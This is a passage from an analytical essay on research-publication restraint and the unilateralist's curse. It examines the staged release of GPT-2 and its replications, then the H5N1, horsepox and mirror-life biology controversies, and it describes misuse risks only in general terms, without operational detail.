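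Shevlane thinks the structure of companies helped. University departments have little power to stop anyone from publishing, but a company can review papers before publication and overrule its researchers. It also employs lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about what it publishes. Cameron was in touch with his counterparts elsewhere. An attempt at explicit agreement was less successful. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests could not agree on whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publication.

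Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a text generator, in about two months to study machine-written propaganda. They trained it on news articles so that a user could supply a headline and a web address and get a matching story. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published the smaller models, the training code and a set of programs for detecting Grover's output. They did not post the largest model online, but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google.

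Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because then nobody could prepare defences. He held back the largest model mainly because he had heard that some colleagues thought it dangerous, and immediate publication might "rub people the wrong way". So he too partly deferred to a judgement he did not share.

### Connor Leahy's two conversations

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 a myth and that "it was much cooler to do something scary".

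Leahy had emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained in more detail how people might misuse the model, and brought up the Russian disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris told him that he did not expect the release of GPT-2 to do much direct harm, but that he worried about much more powerful systems that laboratories might build later. The laboratories would need time to make those systems safe, and would be less likely to take it if the field expected everyone to publish immediately. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make caution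 normal. This argument changed Leahy's mind completely. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

Leahy was therefore advised to defer, but not because of the unilateralist's curse. The curse would have given him a reason to distrust his own estimate of GPT-2's dangers, since others with similar evidence had held back. Shlegeris largely agreed with his estimate but persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than the model. This argument can persuade someone who is confident in his own judgement, even if he is right. But it applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so a field that always followed it would delay a great deal of useful work just to practise holding back.

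Leahy could not have decided the matter for everyone, because his replica turned out to be far weaker than the original, as he reported in a follow-up post, *Addendum*. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model 109. He had made several beginner's mistakes in evaluating it, and now doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still withheld it, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would undermine his message. He had already published his training code and his instructions for assembling the data in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.

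His mistake shows that the advice can be hard to apply, since he believed he was in a unilateralist situation when he did not yet have the means to take the step.

### The two groups that published

On 20 August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and reported that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Nobody had yet published a model of the largest size, although more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2. By most measures it was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than the one OpenAI had just released.

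In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced it, so they reasoned that many others could too. They also argued that publishing the model would help with defence, because models like GPT-2 were the most effective tool against the text such models generate. They had adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings, so Zellers's decision to publish that code did more to make a full-size model public than his decision to withhold his largest model did to prevent it.

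During their work, the students had emailed the researchers behind GPT-2 for technical advice and got no reply. They did not contact OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish. A conversation like Leahy's might not have changed that plan, but OpenAI never had the chance to try. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, admits that OpenAI could seldom find out how far other groups had got. It recommends better communication between laboratories, because the effect of one decision to publish often depends on what others decide. Advice to consult the group is hard to follow when its members keep their work secret until they publish it.

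In September a team at Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL, which let users choose the style of the text, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum. Critics had cited the difficulty of steering GPT-2's output as a reason not to fear it, and CTRL removed that difficulty. The Salesforce team defended its decision at length, arguing that publication would let others check the results and prepare defences, and that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves through voluntary moratoriums. Shevlane notes that this last argument is close to circular, because the team used it to justify ending the moratorium that others were observing.

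The team also wrote that it had consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, who drew on norms reflecting values from across society. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions, such as how the researchers might come to regret publication within a year. Salesforce answered them in private and kept the answers confidential. The Partnership's member organisations took no part, and its staff did not recommend release. The episode bears out the worry that an actor who chooses whom to consult, and how, can find support for what she already wants to do.

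### Google's free computers

Grover, Leahy's replica, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud computers. Google designs and rents out its own AI chips, which compete with NVIDIA's. Training code for a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, so if the first public replicas of GPT-2 ran on Google's chips, researchers who built on them would find it easiest to rent from Google.

A Google programme called TensorFlow Research Cloud gave researchers free computing time. Leahy had almost given up because the chips it had lent him had too little memory. When its staff wrote to ask about his progress, he mentioned GPT-2, and they offered him a far more powerful machine. He estimated that he used about $43,000 worth of computing. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, most of it wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the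 Google team was happy to help but asked them to publish quietly, because the team did not want news stories about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

Estimates of what a single replication would cost at market prices differ widely:

| Source | Estimated cost of training | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | $50,000 to $100,000 | One month on rented machines; the upper figure allows for trial and error |
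| Howard | about $20,000 | Ten months on purchased machines |
| Shevlane | $25,000 to $50,000 | Rented machines |
| Gokaslan and colleagues | about $50,000 | Rented machines |
| Gokaslan, in interview | under $10,000 | More than a month, with no failed attempts |
| Salesforce researchers | $250,000 | Not stated |

Most of these sums are trivial for a company but out of reach for a student, so Google's gifts enlarged the group of people able to take the step. According to Gokaslan, Google's team wanted to show off its chips, a motive unrelated to the argument over release. NVIDIA's restraint looks less impressive given its own commercial interests. It published the code that would help sell its hardware and withheld the trained model, which would have helped sales much less.

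The Salesforce researchers also concluded that a model's makers cannot control what happens to it after release, because they estimated that adapting an existing language model to a new task could cost as little as $3. They therefore argued that governance should concentrate on users. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost, telling Shevlane that if training is expensive and everything afterwards is cheap, a laboratory that uploads its model gives away its only opportunity to influence how people use it.

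### How long the restraint lasted

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. The upper end matches when OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were published. The lower end may account for Grover, since a determined person could probably have obtained a copy by lying about their identity over email.

Sceptics had expected a shorter delay. Howard had forecast at least a couple of months, and a New York University professor thought that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the model in a month or two. They were roughly right about how soon others could reproduce it, but several groups that succeeded did not release their versions. Part of the delay therefore came from restraint rather than technical difficulty, but it is impossible to say how much because nobody recorded when each group succeeded.

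The prediction that the least cautious capable actor decides the outcome held in the end. Hugging Face, AI21, NVIDIA and the others could delay publication but not prevent it. But the students probably had less influence than it appeared. OpenAI had written on 20 August that it planned to release the largest version within a few months unless its partners' research or evidence of misuse gave it reason not to. It released that version on 5 November, about eleven weeks after OpenGPT-2 appeared. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, even though larger models were now in circulation, to give others a complete example of a staged release to learn from. Cameron conceded to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. If OpenAI would have published in November anyway, the students only brought publication forward by eleven weeks.

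### Evidence of harm

OpenAI gave its larger models to four university groups for study. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. Stories from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, those from the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and those from the largest version 6.91. The field had argued most over the largest version, but its gain in credibility over the 774-million version was less than a third of the previous gain. OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the largest version. In other words, the marginal risk (the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing substitutes) seemed low.

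Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. It then produced consistent propaganda for each. The experiment showed that extremists could use the model to write propaganda, but not that any had tried.

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and fraud, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and no sign that anyone had written the necessary code. They attributed the early talk to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". However, it could not observe intelligence agencies or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with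 language models. A full-size model had also been public for less than three months by then.

OpenAI built a program that could tell the largest model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, but most of its flags would be wrong if machine-written text were rare. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the program were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 of every 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495. About five out of six flags would therefore be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be correct. OpenAI thought that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and concluded that platforms would also have to rely on human judgement and other signals, such as how fast an account posts.

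Later experience was consistent with the monitoring. In 2024 Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company, looked back on the episode in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that it had so far mattered less than he had expected. The most disruptive use, producing low-grade text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. He thought OpenAI had wrongly imagined attackers as skilled as itself, whereas abuse spread only when simple interfaces made the technology easy for anyone to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings.

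Publication seems to have been nearly harmless. If so, the students' estimate was better than that of the people who feared it, and GPT-2 doesn't support the judgement that outcomes of this kind are too often bad. But this one case is little evidence of how often the most optimistic actor is right, and it doesn't show that OpenAI was unreasonable in February, when nobody had measured the effects.

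### Whether withholding hindered defence

Some critics thought that the restraint itself did harm. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Howard had warned in February that a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000 to train its own model, while the small organisations that might help to expose the campaign could not. On this view, OpenAI was for a time the spoiler, a single pessimist delaying something useful.

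Researchers who wanted to study GPT-2 had good reason to complain, and OpenAI's caution towards them helped to produce two of the models that undercut that caution. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI offered his colleagues only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions, and did not let them change how it chose each word from the likely candidates. They built Grover instead. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own model after failing to get access.

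The technical claim behind the criticism, that defenders needed the text generator itself, is weaker. OpenAI had published large samples of text from all four versions in May, so anyone could train a detector on the output of models they could not download. Solaiman and colleagues got their best results from RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text. It consistently detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did, which partly contradicts the Grover team's finding that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. But Solaiman and colleagues also found that a detector trained on text produced with one rule for choosing words could do no better than guessing on text produced with another. Outsiders who could not change the rule were therefore at a disadvantage, as Zellers had said. Letting many researchers run the model under supervision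 would have met much of this complaint without making the model public, and Shevlane regards the lack of a way to do this as a weakness of the scheme.

Clark came to believe that the slow release had spurred others to build and publish similar models, because they saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to correct it. He suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it. Leahy, Zellers and the Brown students gave Shevlane accounts that support this view. But immediate publication would have made the full model public in February, and no replication provoked by the delay could have done so sooner. The provocation lost OpenAI some of the time it was trying to gain and some goodwill among researchers, and it led more people to learn how to train large models.

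Clark also doubted whether a longer delay would have achieved anything. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, a fall of at least a hundredfold even on his more cautious estimate, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes cheaper so fast. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 figure at about $20. At that price a student no longer needs a sponsor, and too many people would have to hold back for anyone to contact them all.

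## Publishing dangerous biology: bird flu, horsepox and mirror life

Biologists were arguing over whether to publish dangerous findings long before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and by 2011 they had committees to help settle the arguments. Much of the dispute concerns dual-use research, whose results can be used for both protection and attack. The possible harm is also much greater than with GPT-2, because a contagious virus can spread far beyond where someone releases it, whether on purpose or by accident.

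### Bird flu

H5N1, a strain of influenza, began to devastate flocks of birds in 1997. It rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Health officials feared it would one day spread easily between people, and in 2006 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for research into how that might happen. The NIH then funded two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The groups worked independently, according to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). By 2011 each had made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do.

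The decision about publishing then passed through many hands:

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | Fouchier and Kawaoka | Submit papers to *Science* and *Nature* |
| November 2011 | US advisory board | Unanimously recommends publishing the conclusions without the details |
| December 2011 | US health department | Agrees, and passes this on as a non-binding request |
| January 2012 | Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers | Pause such experiments for 60 days |
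| February 2012 | 22 experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) | Prefer full publication, after a delay |
| March 2012 | US advisory board | Backs Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6 |
| April 2012 | US health department | Accepts the new advice |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature* and *Science* | Publish the papers |

The board was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government set up after somebody posted anthrax spores to several public figures in 2001. Its 22 voting members came from biology, medicine, security and law. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a 2012 article from *Nature*, describes why the board saw the work so late. The board had recommended in 2007 that researchers look for such risks at the start of a project, but scientists resisted new procedures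 and the recommendation had little effect. The board therefore had to judge two finished manuscripts.

The board's members spent more than five weeks on the bird flu papers and exchanged hundreds of emails. They worried that somebody could repeat the experiments from a full description. According to Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, they also worried that publication would lead more laboratories to take up the work, making an accident more likely. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, kept reminding his colleagues that "you can't unring a bell", meaning that publication could not be undone.

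The board could only advise, and its recommendation held because the authors and editors cooperated. Butler reports that *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to leave the details out, provided the US government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

The government could not meet that condition, for reasons set out in the WHO report that the National Academies reprinted. The experts in Geneva thought nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details with laboratories worldwide while keeping them confidential. They also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Many flu researchers had already seen the papers. In March, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export-control and freedom-of-information laws would also be obstacles. Withholding results could also have damaged a hard-won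 agreement under which countries with outbreaks share virus samples. The board now had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not at all, although its acting chair, Paul Keim, and several other members would still have preferred controlled access.

Kawaoka's virus was less dangerous, and all 18 members present voted to publish his paper. They split over Fouchier's paper. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that they disagreed about the facts. The majority thought his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve along other paths, so looking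 for the laboratory's mutations could distract from the ones that mattered.

Both sides had read the same manuscript and heard the same author answer questions. Keim said that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy. People with the best available information still made widely different estimates, so the spread of errors that drives the curse does not come only from ignorance. Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed with the majority.

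The prediction that the least cautious actor able to publish will decide the outcome did not hold here. Fouchier and Kawaoka both wanted to publish but held off for months, and by the time their papers appeared, a majority of the board had come to support publication. Nobody found out whether they would have held off after a final refusal. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reports that he said he was prepared to publish without one. The dispute over the licence requirement continued after the paper was published. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* records that an appeal court later annulled, on procedural grounds, a ruling in the government's favour.

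The answer also depended on who was asked. The advisory board unanimously opposed full publication in November. Three months later, the WHO's 22 experts, mostly flu researchers and some of them directly involved in the work, favoured it. Osterholm complained that the presentations to the board in March were one-sided. Another member, Michael Imperiale, admitted he had considered that the NIH funded both the experiments and many of the people judging them, but said he voted according to his conscience. Bostrom and colleagues left open how to choose the group an actor should defer to, and in this case two defensible choices gave opposite answers.

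Everyone involved roughly followed the principle of conformity. They waited, shared what they knew and put the matter to a vote, and the vote favoured publication. Deferring to a group can therefore still lead to publication. The process also had a downside, because months of public dispute showed the world which experiments frightened the experts. Lewis, Millett and colleagues warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that late attempts at secrecy often have this effect. They use "information hazard" to mean a risk that arises from spreading true information. They consider the arguments for and against publishing the bird flu papers largely unresolved.

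On the day the board met in March, the US government introduced a policy requiring its agencies to check the projects they funded for dangerous dual-use work. The policy covered federally funded research and a list of dangerous pathogens, but the next major dispute involved neither federal money nor a listed pathogen.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially still hold the virus. Horsepox is a related virus that does not make people ill and has probably died out in nature. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made it from synthetic DNA. Tonix, a drug company in New York, paid for the work because it hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that anyone trying to recreate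 smallpox could learn from the approach.

NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. In November 2016, in a late addition to the agenda, he told its members that he had already made the virus. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act". Evans answered that in 2015 he had told another WHO group he was discussing such a project with a company.

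Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, add that they obtained every approval their university required, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replies in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that nobody sought the WHO committee's approval, and that nobody has published what the other reviewers were told or how they weighed it. He thinks the usual reviews dealt with laboratory accidents, when the main danger lay in the information.

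Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quoted the core of his argument. Suppose 100 scientists, all acting in good faith, each consider whether to synthesise horsepox. It stays unmade only if all of them decide against it. If each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Lentzos concluded that because the American policy did not require anyone to decide collectively, it left such decisions to the most extreme outlier. She wanted researchers, funders and publishers to have to prove that such work was safe.

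Lewis's hundred scientists are imaginary, and the chance depends heavily on their number, falling to 18% with 20 scientists and 5% with five. Nobody has published a count of the groups that could have made horsepox in 2016. Many laboratories could have obtained the materials, so the main barrier was skill. Noyce and Evans say the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, expected it to remain difficult even after publication. However, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history from 2026, says many molecular biologists could carry out the published protocol. If the history is right, the horsepox paper enlarged the group able to take the next step.

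It is also unclear whether any other group had considered making horsepox and decided it was too dangerous, since none has said so publicly. Many specialists had thought it impossible because the virus is so large and complex. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that success had seemed so unlikely that "maybe we didn't spend as much time as you might think" on the implications. If nobody else had seriously considered the idea, Evans may have been the first to try rather than the least cautious of many.

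But restraint of this kind is rarely recorded. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed vaccinated mice. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues, stories then circulated about other researchers who had found something similarly alarming, thrown away their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the next scientist to have the same idea could not have learned from their decisions. Horsepox is therefore a plausible but unproven instance of the curse, even though it has become a standard example, which Joshua Lewis and colleagues use to open their study of unilateral decisions.

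Money also makes it harder to tell whether the curse explains this case. If regulators approved the vaccine, Tonix could have received a voucher for faster review of another drug, and companies can sell such vouchers for hundreds of millions of dollars. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that people with a financial interest were driving the decision. Evans said he would gain nothing personally from sales of the vaccine, though he worked as a consultant for Tonix. If profit drove the decision, telling people to distrust their own estimates would not have helped much.

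Talking to more people might have prevented the horsepox synthesis. Evans and his co-authors wrote that the only known specimen of natural horsepox was unavailable. NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a sample and that Evans had asked about it in 2014. He did not pursue it because he feared that an old restriction on the Mongolian sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Lederman did not learn that the sample was available until 2017, and said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known. Of the biological cases, this one gives the most concrete support for the advice to consult others, since one conversation between the two partners could have removed the reason for the experiment.

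### Whether horsepox was worth it

Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, examines the vaccine that was supposed to justify the risk. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, argues that the promised benefit rests on four assumptions, all of which must hold:

- Modern smallpox vaccines descend from horsepox.
- Horsepox would be safer than the virus in those vaccines.
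- Existing vaccines are not safe enough.
- Somebody will pay for a new one.

He doubts all four assumptions. The strain Evans copied came from a sick horse in 1976 and appears from its genes to be a cousin of the vaccine virus rather than an ancestor. Older vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, but newer ones do not appear to, and several governments had already stockpiled them. The US government, the only buyer large enough to support a new vaccine, had said it wanted to improve the ones it had. Even if each assumption had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about a quarter.

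Inglesby also argues that Tonix could have tested its vaccine without publishing how to make the virus. He rejects the defence that the experiment was useful because it proved synthesis was possible, since researchers could use the same reasoning to justify creating almost any new danger.

By contrast, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, argue that the horsepox paper doesn't explain how to make smallpox. They say the two viruses differ considerably, so adapting the work to smallpox would take expertise, money and much trial and error. An expert could probably do it, but the paper would be of little use to anyone else. They also list benefits that Koblentz mostly leaves aside, including cancer treatments, vaccines against other diseases such as mpox, and faster responses to new outbreaks. Noyce and Evans also cite benefits for cancer and malaria,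 and say that experts could already have found the necessary knowledge in earlier papers.

Gigi Gronvall works at the centre that Inglesby directs, yet the two reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether publication was worthwhile. Publishing the horsepox work was therefore the kind of disputed step where the curse is strongest.

The vaccine has not settled the matter. In August 2026, more than eight years after publication, Infection Control Today (2026) still described it as an investigational candidate. Tonix's undated page *TNX-801* lists it as preclinical, meaning that trials in people have not begun, though the company reports that in monkeys it was safe and produced immune responses. Tonix now presents it as a vaccine against smallpox and also mpox, one of the uses that DiEuliis and Gronvall foresaw.

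Nobody is known to have used the horsepox paper to make smallpox, but this is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe. If the paper had added a 1% chance of a smallpox attack every year, which would be an enormous danger, there would still be a 91% chance of nine years without one. Someone who initially thought the paper was equally likely to have added that risk or none should now think it about 48% likely that it added the risk. The same applies to bird flu, where a 1% annual risk would leave an 87% chance of fourteen years without an attack. An accident is possible too. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* attributes the 1977 influenza epidemic to a Soviet vaccine trial or an escape from a laboratory.

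The experiment changed what people regarded as normal. According to Koblentz (2020), *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, hardly anyone objected when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, the virus used in older smallpox vaccines.

### One willing journal

Publishing the horsepox experiment, like running it, required only one willing actor. Lentzos reports that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Inglesby draws the general lesson that many journals may refuse a dangerous paper, but its authors need only one to accept it.

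Suppose each journal correctly refuses a harmful paper 80% of the time and the journals judge independently. An author who tries up to three journals has a 49% chance of acceptance, and one who tries up to ten has an 89% chance. Although journals consider a paper one after another, submissions are confidential, so an editor seldom knows that another journal has refused it, let alone why. At least one journal that declined the horsepox paper mentioned security, but journals reject most papers for ordinary reasons, so a rejection is not necessarily a judgement about danger. Requiring authors to disclose earlier refusals on security grounds would give later editors evidence they now lack.

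*PLOS ONE* reviewed the risk through a committee of about seven people, who discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and agreed its scientific value outweighed the concerns. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well and served with him on a WHO committee. He told NPR that his colleagues had enough expertise to decide without consulting outside security experts. Several outsiders, including Inglesby, wrote to the journal to oppose publication. One asked whether the journal could hold back some details during a wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the journal's committee, saw the letters only a few days before publication and doubted they would have changed his mind.

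The committee's members had similar training and knew the same people, so they probably made many of the same errors. Arturo Casadevall, who edits another journal and had served on the bird flu board, said scientific expertise does not equip an editor to judge how others might misuse a result. He wanted a national body that editors could consult.

Even if every journal had refused the horsepox paper, the work might still have become public. Lederman pointed out that a patent application would have disclosed it anyway. *Nature* and *Science* acted together over bird flu after the US government drew both into the same process, but no government did this for horsepox. Inglesby therefore thinks review should happen before the experiment, when there is nothing yet to leak and fewer people have a stake in the result. The 2018 paper *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information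 hazards* also notes that current incentives discourage scientists from seeking early advice. It asks authors, reviewers, editors and journalists to be careful even about citing dangerous details that are already public.

### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of biologists tried to settle whether anyone should make mirror bacteria before anyone was able to. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form in their proteins and one in their DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop such a bacterium, and it would have few natural predators. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants.

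Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how worried scientists first discussed the danger of mirror life in small private meetings. Then 38 of them, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that the group did not believe anyone was still actively trying to make the bacteria.

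The people best placed to take the step had therefore agreed not to take it and said so publicly, which removed an uncertainty that had affected the horsepox case. A scientist who now thinks of making a mirror bacterium can learn that well-informed people considered and rejected the idea, and can read why. Cohen and Li's theory suggests that people learn more from a refusal they can see than from one they have to imagine.

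Other institutions soon supported the warning. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, with government regulation to follow. The WHO published guidance in February 2026, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that the warning prompted.

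Participants in these meetings largely agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous, but they differed, mostly over where to draw the line on research that might lead to one. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and cannot reproduce, and some could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror genomes and other enabling technologies could be key steps towards a living organism. It also says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, which is hard to reconcile with the belief stated in the earlier warning that nobody is pursuing them. The two statements may refer to different work, since a chemist who makes a mirror enzyme for medical use has also, in a sense, taken a step towards mirror life.

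A ban on the final step hardly affects scientists today, because none of them can take that step. A ban on mirror enzymes would end some of their current projects, so those scientists would have more reason to resist it. But the longer the earlier research continues, the more people will be able to take the final step, which would make the curse stronger. BBC Science Focus quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which concluded in March 2026 that progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and widen "the range of actors who might attempt" it.

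On the other hand, the curse depends on disagreement, and informed people seem to disagree less about mirror bacteria than they did about horsepox. If nearly everyone thinks the harms far outweigh the benefits, even an unusually optimistic scientist may see that going ahead is a bad idea. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped to write the report, told the AAI (2025), an American association of immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". That standard is demanding, but it is easier to meet when the balance of harm is so clear and nobody's career or company yet depends on the finished product.

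A small group discussed mirror life in private and then published a warning about it. Nobody could take that disclosure back, and it was available to anyone who might want to make mirror life. Lewis, Millett and colleagues describe an earlier case in which American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. The mirror life group could argue in its defence that the work was already under way in the open and that others might have completed it without seeing the danger. The Australian government reasoned similarly when it judged that publishing the mousepox result was safer than keeping it secret.

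So far the least cautious actor has not decided the outcome for mirror life, and some people have changed their plans because of the advice against making it. But nobody has yet been able to defy that advice. The example shows that a small group whose members have little to lose can agree on restraint years in advance. It is still unknown whether the agreement will hold once a laboratory can make a mirror organism in a few months.

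### Controlled access to hazardous findings

The bird flu board's majority and minority agreed that scientists urgently needed a way to share sensitive results only with people who could use them for protection. Without one, those who saw both dangers and benefits in the results had to choose between publishing them in full and withholding them entirely.

Withholding information can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they believed no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out that this also prevented most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When the discoverers eventually shared samples, other scientists found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins did work against it. One team's caution had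 delayed the correction of its own mistake. Lewis, Millett and colleagues recommend disclosing dangerous findings in the way that most favours defenders over attackers, which will often mean telling some people and not others.

This approach was recently tried in the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how the US government and the companies began to consider strengthening these checks after the horsepox paper. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could disguise harmful ones from the screening software. Before publishing, the team worked with screening companies to fix the weakness, and the improved software caught most but not all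 of the disguised designs. The paper described the general result, while the team deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. This non-profit checks who is asking for the material and why before granting access, with closer checks for more dangerous material.

This is close to what the bird flu board had wanted in 2012, and it worked partly because the problem was easier. Those who most needed the Microsoft data were a limited number of companies and specialists, whereas health officials in dozens of countries had a claim to the bird flu results. The defenders could also fix their software before the paper appeared, but there is no equivalent way to make a population immune to a virus. An organisation to run the system already existed, so the journal did not have to wait for a government to set one up.

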